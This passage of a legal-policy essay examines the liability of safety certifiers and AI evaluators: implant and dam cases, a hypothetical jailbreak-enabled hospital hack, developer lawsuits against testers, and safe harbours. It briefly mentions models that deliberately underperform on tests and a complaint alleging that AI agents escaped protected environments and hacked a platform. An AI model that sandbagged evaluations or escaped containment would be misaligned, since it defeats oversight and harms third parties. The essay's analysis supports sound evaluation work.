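Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to the fraud. In February 2020 it ruled on a claim by a health insurer that had paid for women to have their implants removed. The judges held that the rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, so a breach can lead to liability, and told a lower court to look at the facts again.

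French courts disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Court of Cassation revived the claims in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. By then, French and German courts had reached opposite results over the same factory's certificate, mainly because judges differed on how suspicious a competent auditor should have been.

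### The Brumadinho dam

No one has accused TÜV Rheinland's auditors of knowing what was in the implants, but prosecutors in Brazil have accused another certifier's engineers of knowingly approving a dangerous dam.

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil. The mud killed 270 people, most of whom worked for the mine's owner, Vale. Prosecutors and the victims' families count 272 deaths because two of the victims were pregnant. In September 2018, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection group separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable. Without a valid declaration, Vale would have had to stop work at the mine.

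In a May 2018 email that is evidence in the case, an engineer at the subsidiary told colleagues that the dam would probably miss the minimum safety factor of 1.3. A safety factor compares a structure's strength with the load on it, so 1.3 means 30 per cent more strength than it needs to stand. The engineer wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration if the dam missed the minimum, and expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. According to prosecutors, the final figure was 1.09.

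TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It maintains that the declaration complied with Brazilian rules and that Vale was in charge of the dam's safety. A panel of engineers hired by Vale's lawyers later found that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress before it failed. This finding may help people accused of ignoring cracks or leaks in the final weeks. It is much less relevant to the decision to sign the declaration, because a low safety factor is a reason for concern even when a dam looks sound.

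*Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reports that the criminal charges in Brazil are for intentional homicide. These are much graver than the charges in L'Aquila, where Italian prosecutors accused the earthquake experts of negligence. Under Brazilian law, a person who foresees that others may die and accepts the risk can be guilty of intentional homicide even without wanting to kill, so the engineers' private doubts are central to the prosecution.

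State prosecutors first charged 16 people, but the Superior Court of Justice threw out the indictment because the case belonged in federal court, according to Mining.com's *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds*. A federal court began hearing evidence on 23 February 2026, more than seven years after the collapse. TRF6's *Linha do tempo 2026* (2026), a notice from the regional federal court, listed 17 defendants, including the companies Vale and TÜV SÜD.

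Three TÜV SÜD engineers and a Vale engineer asked Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to end their prosecution, but the judges unanimously refused on 16 June 2026, Carneiro (2026) reported in *Tragédia de Brumadinho*. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not find them guilty. In April the same court had revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026). In early December, his lawyers were asking the Supreme Court to overturn that decision, Campos (2026) wrote in *Ex-Vale aciona STF para trancar ações por Brumadinho*.

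Relatives of the dead and the town of Brumadinho have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the group has its headquarters. Engineers who certified the dam are due to testify there, according to *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026). A civil court could still hold TÜV SÜD liable if the criminal court acquitted its engineers, because carelessness is easier to prove than acceptance of a deadly risk.

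Brasil de Fato reported that the Superior Court of Justice upheld a fine of 86 million reais on Vale for omitting information about the dam's stability from what it told the authorities. When inspectors share their doubts only with a dam's owner, those doubts do little to protect the people living below it.

Individual inspectors had been prosecuted before Brumadinho. According to Mondaq, a Greek judge found the technical director of the Hellenic Register of Shipping, a classification society, guilty of negligence after the cargo ship *Iron Antonis* sank in the Atlantic in 1994 with all 24 of its crew.

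### What courts weigh

No single test explains all these rulings, but judges repeatedly weigh a few considerations, including how much control the inspector had over the hazard. In the 1990s a villager in Bangladesh, Binod Sutradhar, fell ill from arsenic in his drinking water. The British Geological Survey had tested water in the region in 1992 and reported on many elements, but had not tested for arsenic. The House of Lords rejected his claim in 2006 because the geologists had no control over the water supply and no responsibility for making it safe. Lord Hoffmann contrasted them with the inspector and the association in *Perrett*, who could keep the plane on the ground.

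By the same logic, an inspector who has the power to stop an activity may be liable for failing to do so. Canadian government inspectors knew that a small airline, Wapiti Aviation, was breaking safety rules, but did too little before one of its planes crashed in 1984. The courts held the government responsible for a third of the damages owed to passengers' families. Most AI evaluators can publish a warning but cannot stop a release, so their legal position is closer to that of the geologists.

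Judges also ask who relied on the inspection. Lord Steyn noted that the cargo owners in *Marc Rich* did not even know that NKK had surveyed the ship. But an injured person need not always have read the certificate. If a plane cannot take off without one, a certifier's mistake can lead the pilot to fly an unsafe plane and injure a passenger.

Courts give the most weight to physical injury, which helps explain why inspectors are seldom held liable for false alarms. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998), a safety inspector had made excessive demands on a bungee jump operator. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed his duty to the public, not to the business he was inspecting. Two years earlier, according to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996), the same court had made a council compensate the owners of a guest house because its inspector had threatened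 to close them down unless they carried out building work that turned out to be unnecessary. The rulings are hard to reconcile, but the later one better protects inspectors who are too cautious.

A certifier's public function can count for or against liability. Lord Steyn treated NKK's work for safety at sea as a reason to protect it from cargo claims, while in *Perrett* the certifiers' official role made it more reasonable for passengers to rely on them. A nonprofit AI evaluator could make Lord Steyn's argument, but it would be much less persuasive against a claimant who had been injured.

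The inspector's contract matters most when the client sues. After the cruise ship *Sundancer* sank in 1984, its owner claimed $264 million from the American Bureau of Shipping, which had charged $85,000 for its services. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1993, partly because nobody would have agreed to insure a ship for such a fee. The scope of the inspector's work can also matter when someone other than the client sues. TÜV Rheinland could argue that nobody had asked it to open an implant, whereas TÜV SÜD had signed a declaration on the dam's stability.

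## Could people harmed by an AI system sue the organisation that tested it?

People injured with the help of an AI model could sue an evaluator that wrongly reported the model to be harmless, but in most circumstances they would probably lose. Their claim would be strongest if they could show that the developer released the model because of a careless report. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought such a claim.

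Claimants have sued developers rather than evaluators. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued in San Francisco to halt further development by five AI companies, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, and entities of OpenAI and SpaceX, none of which is an evaluator.

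Safety tests already feature in lawsuits, though. In its answer to a claim over a suicide, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-4o had passed thorough tests before release (quoted in Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). If developers keep defending themselves with test results, claimants' lawyers will take more interest in whoever did the testing.

### How AI evaluators differ from hazard scientists

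Unlike an earthquake, an AI model has a maker, often a rich company that chose to release it, and an injured person's lawyer will normally sue that company first. There is more reason to sue the evaluator if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Women with PIP implants, for example, sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP was insolvent. Ramakrishnan points out that the worst AI disasters could bankrupt even the wealthiest developers.

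An AI developer can also remove the hazard. A warning about an earthquake or eruption can only help people get out of the way, so the families in the L'Aquila and Ontake cases had to show how individual victims would have responded. A correct warning from an AI evaluator might lead the developer to withhold the model, which would protect everyone. A court would then need to ask only how the developer would have responded, and the developer keeps records of its decisions. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

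Evaluators depend on the company they are judging. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that they need access to the model and the developer's permission to assess it, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that developers decide who gets access and in what form. A developer may give an evaluator a few days with a model and later change the model. In court, the evaluator could use these limits to explain why it missed something, but the claimant's lawyer could argue that the evaluator wrote a lenient report to keep its access.

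### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator spends two weeks testing a new model and reports that, with its safeguards on, the model gives no serious help with hacking. The developer releases the model. Four months later, a man with little technical skill gets around the safeguards using a trick from a web forum, and uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital cannot use its computers for three days, and a patient dies because her doctors cannot see her allergy records. Her husband sues the evaluator for negligence.

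He could easily prove damage. The hospital would find it harder to recover the income it lost when operations were cancelled, because a court may treat that loss as pure economic loss.

He would find it much harder to prove that the evaluator owed his wife a duty of care. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongs other than broken contracts) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally have to take reasonable care, and a developer creates such a risk by building and releasing a model. This reasoning does not carry over easily to the evaluator, because it did neither, and the husband's complaint is that it failed to notice a danger the developer had created.

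In the United States he would probably turn to section 324A, the rule on carelessly performed services that protect third parties. He need not show that his wife had heard of the evaluator, because the developer's reliance on the report is enough. But if the developer's own team had already concluded that the model was harmless, the report may have changed nothing. The husband would have a better case if the developer had no hacking specialists and left the question to the evaluator.

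An English judge would look closely at how much control the evaluator had, as the House of Lords did with the defendant in the arsenic case, and most AI evaluators cannot stop a release. An evaluator would face a much greater risk of liability if a law or a contract required its approval before the developer could release a model.

Products liability, which sometimes makes a company pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, would not help the husband against the evaluator. Ramakrishnan notes that a federal court in Florida has already treated a chatbot as a product, but products liability covers those who sell or distribute a product, and an evaluator does neither.

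Lawmakers could create a legal duty that judges have not recognised. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a chapter of a report by a US government agency, left open whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits as "public fiduciaries", who would answer to the public as well as to their clients. In comments to the agency, The Future Society objected to making auditors solely liable because this would assume that they could detect novel risks. It preferred that developers, auditors and the companies that deploy AI share liability.

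### What would a careful evaluator have done?

To prove a breach, the husband would need to show that a competent evaluator would have found the weakness. The evaluator looks careless if the attacker used a trick that had been on a public forum for months and the evaluator never tried it, but not if the attacker invented something that surprised the whole field.

Most cases would fall in between, and the court would have no settled standard to apply. English courts judge professionals by the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 medical case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that under this test a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. The test works well for surgeons because there are thousands of them. There are few leading AI evaluators, and Ramakrishnan observes that many of their founders and staff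 came from the same AI companies. A judge might reasonably doubt whether a few dozen former colleagues count as an independent body of opinion.

American courts give weight to an industry's normal practice but do not treat it as decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not providing a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. A radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find an evaluator careless for skipping a cheap and obvious test, even if its competitors also skipped it.

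Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force, because courts can use them as evidence of reasonable practice. A court may therefore judge an evaluator against a standard that its own field wrote as an aspiration. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors confirm they are testing the model the developer will release, attack its safeguards hard, and watch for models that deliberately underperform. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce were among the paper's many contributors. The paper states that authorship does not imply an organisation's endorsement, but the husband's lawyer would still read the recommendations to the jury and ask which of them the evaluator had followed.

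A trial might also take place years after the test, when the forum trick may seem too obvious to miss. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that courts will have to decide what was reasonable at a particular moment while the technology and industry practice keep changing. The evaluator would need records of what it tried and what other evaluators were doing at the time.

Two weeks of testing is not necessarily careless, because a professional may accept a small job if they are honest about how small it is. The evaluator would face greater legal risk if it wrote a conclusion that two weeks of work could not support.

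Ramakrishnan proposes making it easier to sue developers by letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. That inference is reasonable for the company that trained and released the model, but much weaker for an outsider who tested it for a fortnight, perhaps for a different danger, so the husband would still need an expert witness. He might struggle to find one because independent testers, Ramakrishnan notes, have strong reasons not to jeopardise their access to developers' systems.

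### The attacker, the developer and the cause of death

The attacker deserves most of the blame, and the evaluator would argue that his crime broke the chain of causation between the report and the death. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that in American law a third party's misuse now tends to prevent liability only if it was unforeseeable. An evaluator hired to test for hacking would struggle to show that a hacker's attack was unforeseeable.

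Foreseeability may not be enough to establish liability, however. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, because they thought liability would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. They expect states to differ over AI in the same way. A judge reluctant to hold the developer responsible for the attacker's crime would be even more reluctant to hold the evaluator responsible.

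*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a related defence, in which a developer argues that a user who gets round its safeguards breaks the chain of causation. The paper would allow this defence only when the user's method was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer with weak safeguards could escape liability. The same rule seems sensible for evaluators, because those whose job was to test the safeguards should have found any easy way round them.

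Kierans and colleagues draw a stricter lesson from nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. The analogy works well for developers, who can secure their own models, but poorly for evaluators, who usually cannot change the models they test.

The husband would also have to prove that a better report would have saved his wife. This depends on how the developer would have reacted to an alarming result and on whether the attacker could have carried out the attack without this model. If the developer had promised in its written safety policy not to release a model that failed this test, the husband could use the policy to argue that it would have withheld the model. The evaluator could argue the opposite if the developer had released other models despite similar warnings.

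The attacker might have used another company's model or one that anybody can download. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that victims of a cyberattack may never learn that AI was involved. Ramakrishnan adds that even if they do, they will often struggle to show which model the attacker used if it was a downloaded copy, because the developer has no logs of how people use those copies.

Suppose the evidence shows a 70 per cent chance that a correct report would have stopped the release, and a 70 per cent chance that the attacker would have failed without this model. Each is more likely than not, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49 per cent, slightly too low for the husband to win. Juries seldom multiply probabilities, and they might find for him after considering each question separately.

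Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan describes the "heeding presumption", under which a court assumes that a person who received no proper warning would have followed one. He also cites *Zuchowicz* (1998), where an appeal court held that a jury may conclude that a wrongful act caused an accident if the act was wrongful because it made that kind of accident more likely. He expects this sort of leniency to help people sue developers over cyberattacks.

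It would probably help them less against evaluators. A patient who learns that a drug is dangerous has good reason to stop taking it, but a developer that receives a bad report days before a launch has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Courts are also most lenient about proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless, and carelessness is hard to show in a field without agreed methods.

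### Reports that say more, or less

The wording of the report could decide the case. If the evaluator had tested only the model's hacking skills but written that it was "safe to release", a developer would rely on this far more heavily than on a narrow finding. The evaluator would then have to defend a claim about dangers it had never examined, and that claim would be careless even if the hacking tests were excellent.

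An evaluator that reported only a score, for example that the model had solved three out of 40 hacking exercises, would face much less legal risk. If the score was accurate, the evaluator could say that the developer had drawn its own conclusion from it. The husband might still win if the score was wrong because of a careless mistake, such as a fault in the software that marked the exercises. He might also have a case if the evaluator knew that the developer would treat the score as proof of safety and that the exercises were too hard to show whether the model could do what a hacker needed.

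Suppose the evaluator found that the model gave serious help with hacking, and the developer released it anyway. The evaluator did its job, so the husband's claim should be against the developer. Ramakrishnan notes that evidence that a company knew about a risk can expose it to punitive damages, which are added to compensation as punishment. The husband could argue that the evaluator should have warned hospitals directly, but common-law courts rarely impose such a duty. California requires therapists to protect someone a patient has threatened, but that duty concerns an identifiable victim, and the evaluator did not know which hospital the attacker would choose.

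Keeping a report private would not necessarily protect the evaluator. If a reassuring report went only to the developer, and the developer released the model because of it, the husband could still cite that reliance. Publication matters more for people who claim to have read the report and acted on it themselves.

An evaluator would be in the worst position if it published a reassuring summary while knowing that the full report contained alarming results, as this would resemble the case of the Swiss engineer in Uster. If the developer had insisted on removing those results, the evaluator could blame the developer but would have to explain why it agreed to publish the rest. According to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, METR's arrangement with Anthropic allows METR to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Using that right would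 make the summary less misleading, and so easier to defend.

Evaluators can also add disclaimers, but these offer less protection than they seem to. A clause in the evaluator's contract with the developer does not bind the patient's husband. English law does not let a business use a contract term or a notice to escape liability for a death caused by its negligence. A clear description of what the evaluator did and did not test protects it better than a general denial of responsibility, because it limits what anyone can reasonably rely on. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. If the developer had altered the safeguards a month after the test, such a statement would give the evaluator a good defence.

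### When the test itself causes the harm

Claimants would have a much more straightforward case if the evaluator's own test caused the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues think an AI company could be liable for failing to contain a computer worm that its researchers asked a model to write, if the worm escaped from the test environment and spread to millions of machines. The same reasoning applies to an outside evaluator running the same test, because the evaluator would have created the danger. Claimants would not need to show that anybody had relied on a report.

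The advocacy groups' complaint, filed by Platkin LLP and other lawyers, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from supposedly protected environments within OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform. If agents escaped this way during an evaluator's test, a court would ask whether the evaluator had isolated the model properly and how quickly it noticed the escape. An evaluator could reduce this risk by running its tests on the developer's computers, but it might still be at fault if it gave the agent reckless instructions.

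An evaluator could also be liable for failing to secure dangerous material. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's highest court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft by someone who might use it to kill. He argues that a developer should take similar care when it sends a copy of a model to the government for secret testing, since an enemy could intercept it. An evaluator that stores a copy should expect to be held to the same standard. Most evaluators do not store a copy, but they may keep effective methods of getting round safeguards, or test questions about biological weapons that criminals would find useful.

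### Investors and customers

People who lose only money because of a report would have a weaker claim than the patient's husband. Suppose an investor buys shares in the developer after reading the report, and the price collapses after the hospital attack. The evaluator wrote about hacking, not the value of the shares, and could not know who would invest or how much. American courts would probably reject the claim for the reasons Cardozo gave when he protected accountants from negligence claims by strangers.

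A customer might have a stronger claim. Suppose the developer tells the evaluator that it will show the report to three banks that are considering the model. One bank buys the model because of the report, then loses money when the model proves very bad at resisting hackers' instructions. Many American courts would at least consider the bank's claim, because the evaluator knew who would read the report and what decision they would use it to make. The bank would have to show that the evaluator had tested for this problem and reported on it carelessly. A prominent disclaimer would carry more weight against the bank than against a bereaved husband, because the bank read the report and could have paid for its own tests.

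Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. If evaluators start writing reports for particular buyers, they will find it harder to deny that they expected those buyers to rely on the reports.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts should make AI developers liable for more financial losses than they do now. Under current law, he argues, a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against the company that carelessly developed it. He would extend the developer's duty by borrowing from laws against fraud and other wrongs. His argument concerns companies that release agents capable of such behaviour, so it gives little support to claims against those who test them.

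An evaluator that knowingly published a false result could be liable for fraud to the people it meant to deceive, even where a negligence claim would fail. A company that sold safety certificates might also face action under consumer protection law. Neely notes that when eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they accused it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. An evaluator that advertised a model as "certified safe" would risk a similar accusation.

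### Government testing institutes

Some dangers may be too secret for private evaluators to examine. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes government AI safety institutes as public auditors and cites a proposal that auditors with security clearance should handle tests involving critical risks. If one of these institutes missed a danger, there might be no other outside tester to blame.

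In the United States, the patient's husband would have to sue the federal government over a mistake by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. The discretionary function exception would probably defeat any claim about which dangers the centre chose to test for, how long it spent on them or whether it published the results. He would have a better chance if its staff had skipped a test that their own rules required. Even then, he would have to show that a private evaluator would have been liable in the same circumstances, which raises the problem of duty again.

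Nobody appears to have sought damages from the American or the British institute over a model it tested. The litigation so far concerns secrecy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports on a lawsuit against US agencies, which have been criticised for revealing very little about how they test advanced models. Such a suit could help a future claimant, who would need to know what the government had tested before arguing that the testing was careless.

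Britain has no equivalent of the discretionary function exception. Since 1947 people have been able to sue a government department for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of one. But English courts rarely hold a public body liable for failing to protect people from a danger somebody else created. They are more willing to do so if the public body made the danger worse or took responsibility for a particular person's safety. A general report on a model would probably not be enough to make the institute liable. The husband would have a much stronger claim if the institute had advised the hospital directly that it was safe to connect the model to its patient records, and the attacker had got in through that connection.

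## What legal action can an AI developer take against an evaluator?

An AI developer could sue an evaluator for breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets, hacking or damage to its reputation. Breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, because the two normally have some agreement and the developer does not have to prove carelessness. The developer can also cut off the evaluator's access to its models without going to court. Researchers have lost accounts this way, but no developer appears to have sued anyone over a safety test.

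### Breach of contract

The terms of service for an ordinary account usually forbid users from making the model produce abuse, malware or instructions for weapons, but safety testers have to attempt this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many of the tests that had exposed flaws in AI models.

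The breach of contract would be easy to prove, but to recover more than a token sum, the developer would also have to show a loss. The test costs the developer almost nothing. The serious loss occurs when customers read the findings and leave, and a judge may refuse to award contract damages for that.

X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech there. X alleged that the nonprofit had broken the network's terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case in March 2024. He thought X wanted compensation for harm to its reputation without having to prove that the reports were false. X appealed, and other courts need not follow Breyer, but his reasoning would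 help an evaluator whose report is accurate.

Courts may also reject terms that ban criticism outright. In 2003 a New York judge stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews.

An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement is in a weaker position. It received private information in return for its promise, so a court is more likely to enforce the agreement, and the truth of the report is no defence. The right to free speech may not help either, because in 1991 the US Supreme Court let a campaign adviser sue two newspapers that had published his name after promising not to. An evaluator can also break its promise by accident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes rules meant mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through METR's computer systems.

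Some courts excuse a disclosure that serves the public interest. In the 1980s two former employees of Lion Laboratories, a British maker of breath-testing machines for drivers, leaked internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal refused to block publication, because innocent drivers could be convicted on wrong readings. An evaluator that found a model much more dangerous than its developer admitted could make a similar argument. An English judge would ask whether the evaluator could have told a regulator instead of the public. American courts have no defence as well settled as the English one.

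### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A developer's unpublished training methods would normally qualify. Under US federal law, people misuse a secret if they get it by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or disclose it in breach of a duty to protect it. A court can add punitive damages of up to twice the loss if the misuse was wilful and malicious.

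Under trade secret law, studying a product that anyone can buy is not an improper means of obtaining information, so a researcher with an ordinary account faces little risk of liability. An embedded evaluator faces more risk because it sees the developer's internal records and has promised to protect them.

It is less clear whether a test result can be a trade secret. A developer could argue that competitors would learn from an unreleased model's score how well its latest training method works. This argument is much weaker if the evaluator discloses only the conclusion that the model is dangerous, because that would give competitors little help in building a similar model.

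The same US law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but not an evaluator that publishes the secret. It may also not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and many dangerous capabilities break none.

### Is it hacking to trick a model?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a company sue people who enter its computers without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. It usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000. Longpre and colleagues thought a developer might use the Act against researchers who make a model behave in unintended ways, though they recognised that the law was complicated. OpenAI had already alleged that the *New York Times* was hacking when the newspaper tested a model for its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.

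A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act looks weak against someone with a valid account. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the Act by searching a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who asks a chatbot forbidden questions is likewise using a system she is allowed to use.

An evaluator would be at greater risk of a hacking claim if her questions made the model open other customers' files, or if she returned under another name after the developer banned her. In 2016 a federal appeals court held a company liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because it kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. A developer's weak hacking claim may therefore become a reasonable one if a suspended researcher opens a new account to finish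 her tests.

Another US law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and similar flaws in AI models, but the US Copyright Office refused in 2024. It attributed their difficulties largely to AI companies' control over their own platforms rather than to the ban on circumvention. This suggests that section 1201 is a smaller threat than many researchers feared, but courts have not settled whether using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards counts as circumvention.

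Prosecutors can also bring charges under both laws. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told them not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy covers testing whether a model leaks passwords, but it is much less clear that it covers testing whether a model encourages suicide, because encouraging suicide may not be a security flaw.

### Damage to the developer's reputation

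To win a defamation case, a developer must show that the evaluator published a false statement of fact that damaged the developer's reputation. Trade libel covers false criticism of a product and requires proof of a specific financial loss. In the United States, a prominent company must usually also prove "actual malice", meaning that the evaluator knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth.

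This standard protects testers who describe their findings imprecisely. In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that a Bose loudspeaker made the sound of instruments wander "about the room". A trial judge decided that the sound had actually moved along the wall between the speakers, and found the magazine liable. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that an imprecise description was not proof of malice.

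American courts also protect scientific conclusions drawn from accurately described data. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by ONY, which made a drug for premature babies, over a journal article that reported lower death rates with a competitor's drug. The judges thought scientists should settle such disputes by publishing more research. This protection gives an evaluator a good reason to publish its evidence alongside its conclusion, but the developer may have made it redact the evidence.

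English law is less favourable to evaluators, because the defendant normally has to prove that a damaging statement was true or rely on another defence. A company that sues must still show serious financial loss. English law also gives special protection to peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals, but AI evaluators usually publish their reports on their own websites.

### Losing access

Even if an evaluator could win all these cases, it cannot test a closed model once the developer suspends its account. In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each company offered researchers any protection from lawsuits, how it enforced its rules and whether users could appeal.

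Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies had promised not to sue people who reported flaws, but these promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as a way into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company could not rely on its promise.

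The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its model plagiarised existing pictures. Its terms included a threat to anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

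This evidence came from the authors' own experience and from conversations with colleagues, so it cannot show how common suspensions were. It also leaves out people who were too afraid of the consequences to test a model. Some researchers avoided the problem by studying models they could download, such as Meta's Llama 2, which they could test without an account that a developer could suspend. But testing those models does not show whether a closed model is dangerous.

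Specialist evaluators have more to lose than an academic with one account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats a charitable grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but free credits from a developer as one the evaluator only partly controls. METR has acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that this was one reason it let them quietly withdraw from its *Frontier Risk Report*.

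### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from legal action if they keep to stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. Both would cover any flaw in a model's behaviour, including output that the terms of service forbid.

Under the legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research. It would treat the tests as authorised under anti-hacking law, give up any claim under section 1201, and waive terms of service that restricted the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

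In return, the researcher would test only the systems the developer had listed and would avoid harming users. If she found private data, she would stop, report it and delete her copies. She would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer could not be the sole judge of whether she had followed these rules.

The technical safe harbour would require the developer to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any it wrongly suspended. Developers could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, with each organisation responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The paper acknowledges that a developer could undermine such a system by choosing only a few partners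 or leaving out its critics. As an alternative, it proposes an appeals process with published criteria and decisions and, ideally, independent reviewers.

The paper argues that a safe harbour would not protect criminals who merely posed as researchers, because it covers only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. A developer could therefore still sue anyone who sold a working attack. This argument is a good one as far as lawsuits are concerned, especially since a contract claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

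The reply is less convincing for suspensions. If a developer keeps an account open because its owner falsely claims to be a researcher, the owner may get the dangerous instructions before anyone investigates. For tests involving weapons, approval in advance is safer than an appeal afterwards, but it gives somebody the power to decide who may test.

A developer's promise does not bind prosecutors, and in some countries it is a crime to make a model generate certain images, even to test it. Longpre and colleagues thought governments might have to pass laws to protect this kind of testing.

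OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the scope remained somewhat unclear. In 2025 many of the same researchers published a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, and disclosure programmes that would cover all kinds of flaws and include legal safe harbours. They also proposed a shared centre to pass reports to every affected company, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

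OpenAI has since opened a separate public channel for reporting safety failures in its models' behaviour, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This improves on a system designed for software bugs, but a reporting channel protects researchers only if the company also promises not to sue them or suspend their accounts.

Evaluators have been writing disclosure rules too. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as a trick that defeats safeguards across many subjects. The policy puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, and aims to preserve Transluce's freedom to publish. The distinction is sensible because keeping a working attack secret for 90 days gives the developer time to fix it, whereas delaying a report that a model manipulates its users keeps those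 users from finding out.

### What embedded evaluators have agreed to

Embedded evaluators need more than permission to test, because they have signed contracts and seen secrets. In September 2026, before the first embedding arrangements began, more than 100 people signed an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter came from the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators, and the signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt.

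The letter asks for access equal to that of a developer's highly privileged employees, and for several evaluators with different expertise. It says evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on what they find. They should be free to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited process in which developers could make redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The letter also asks for "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation" and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

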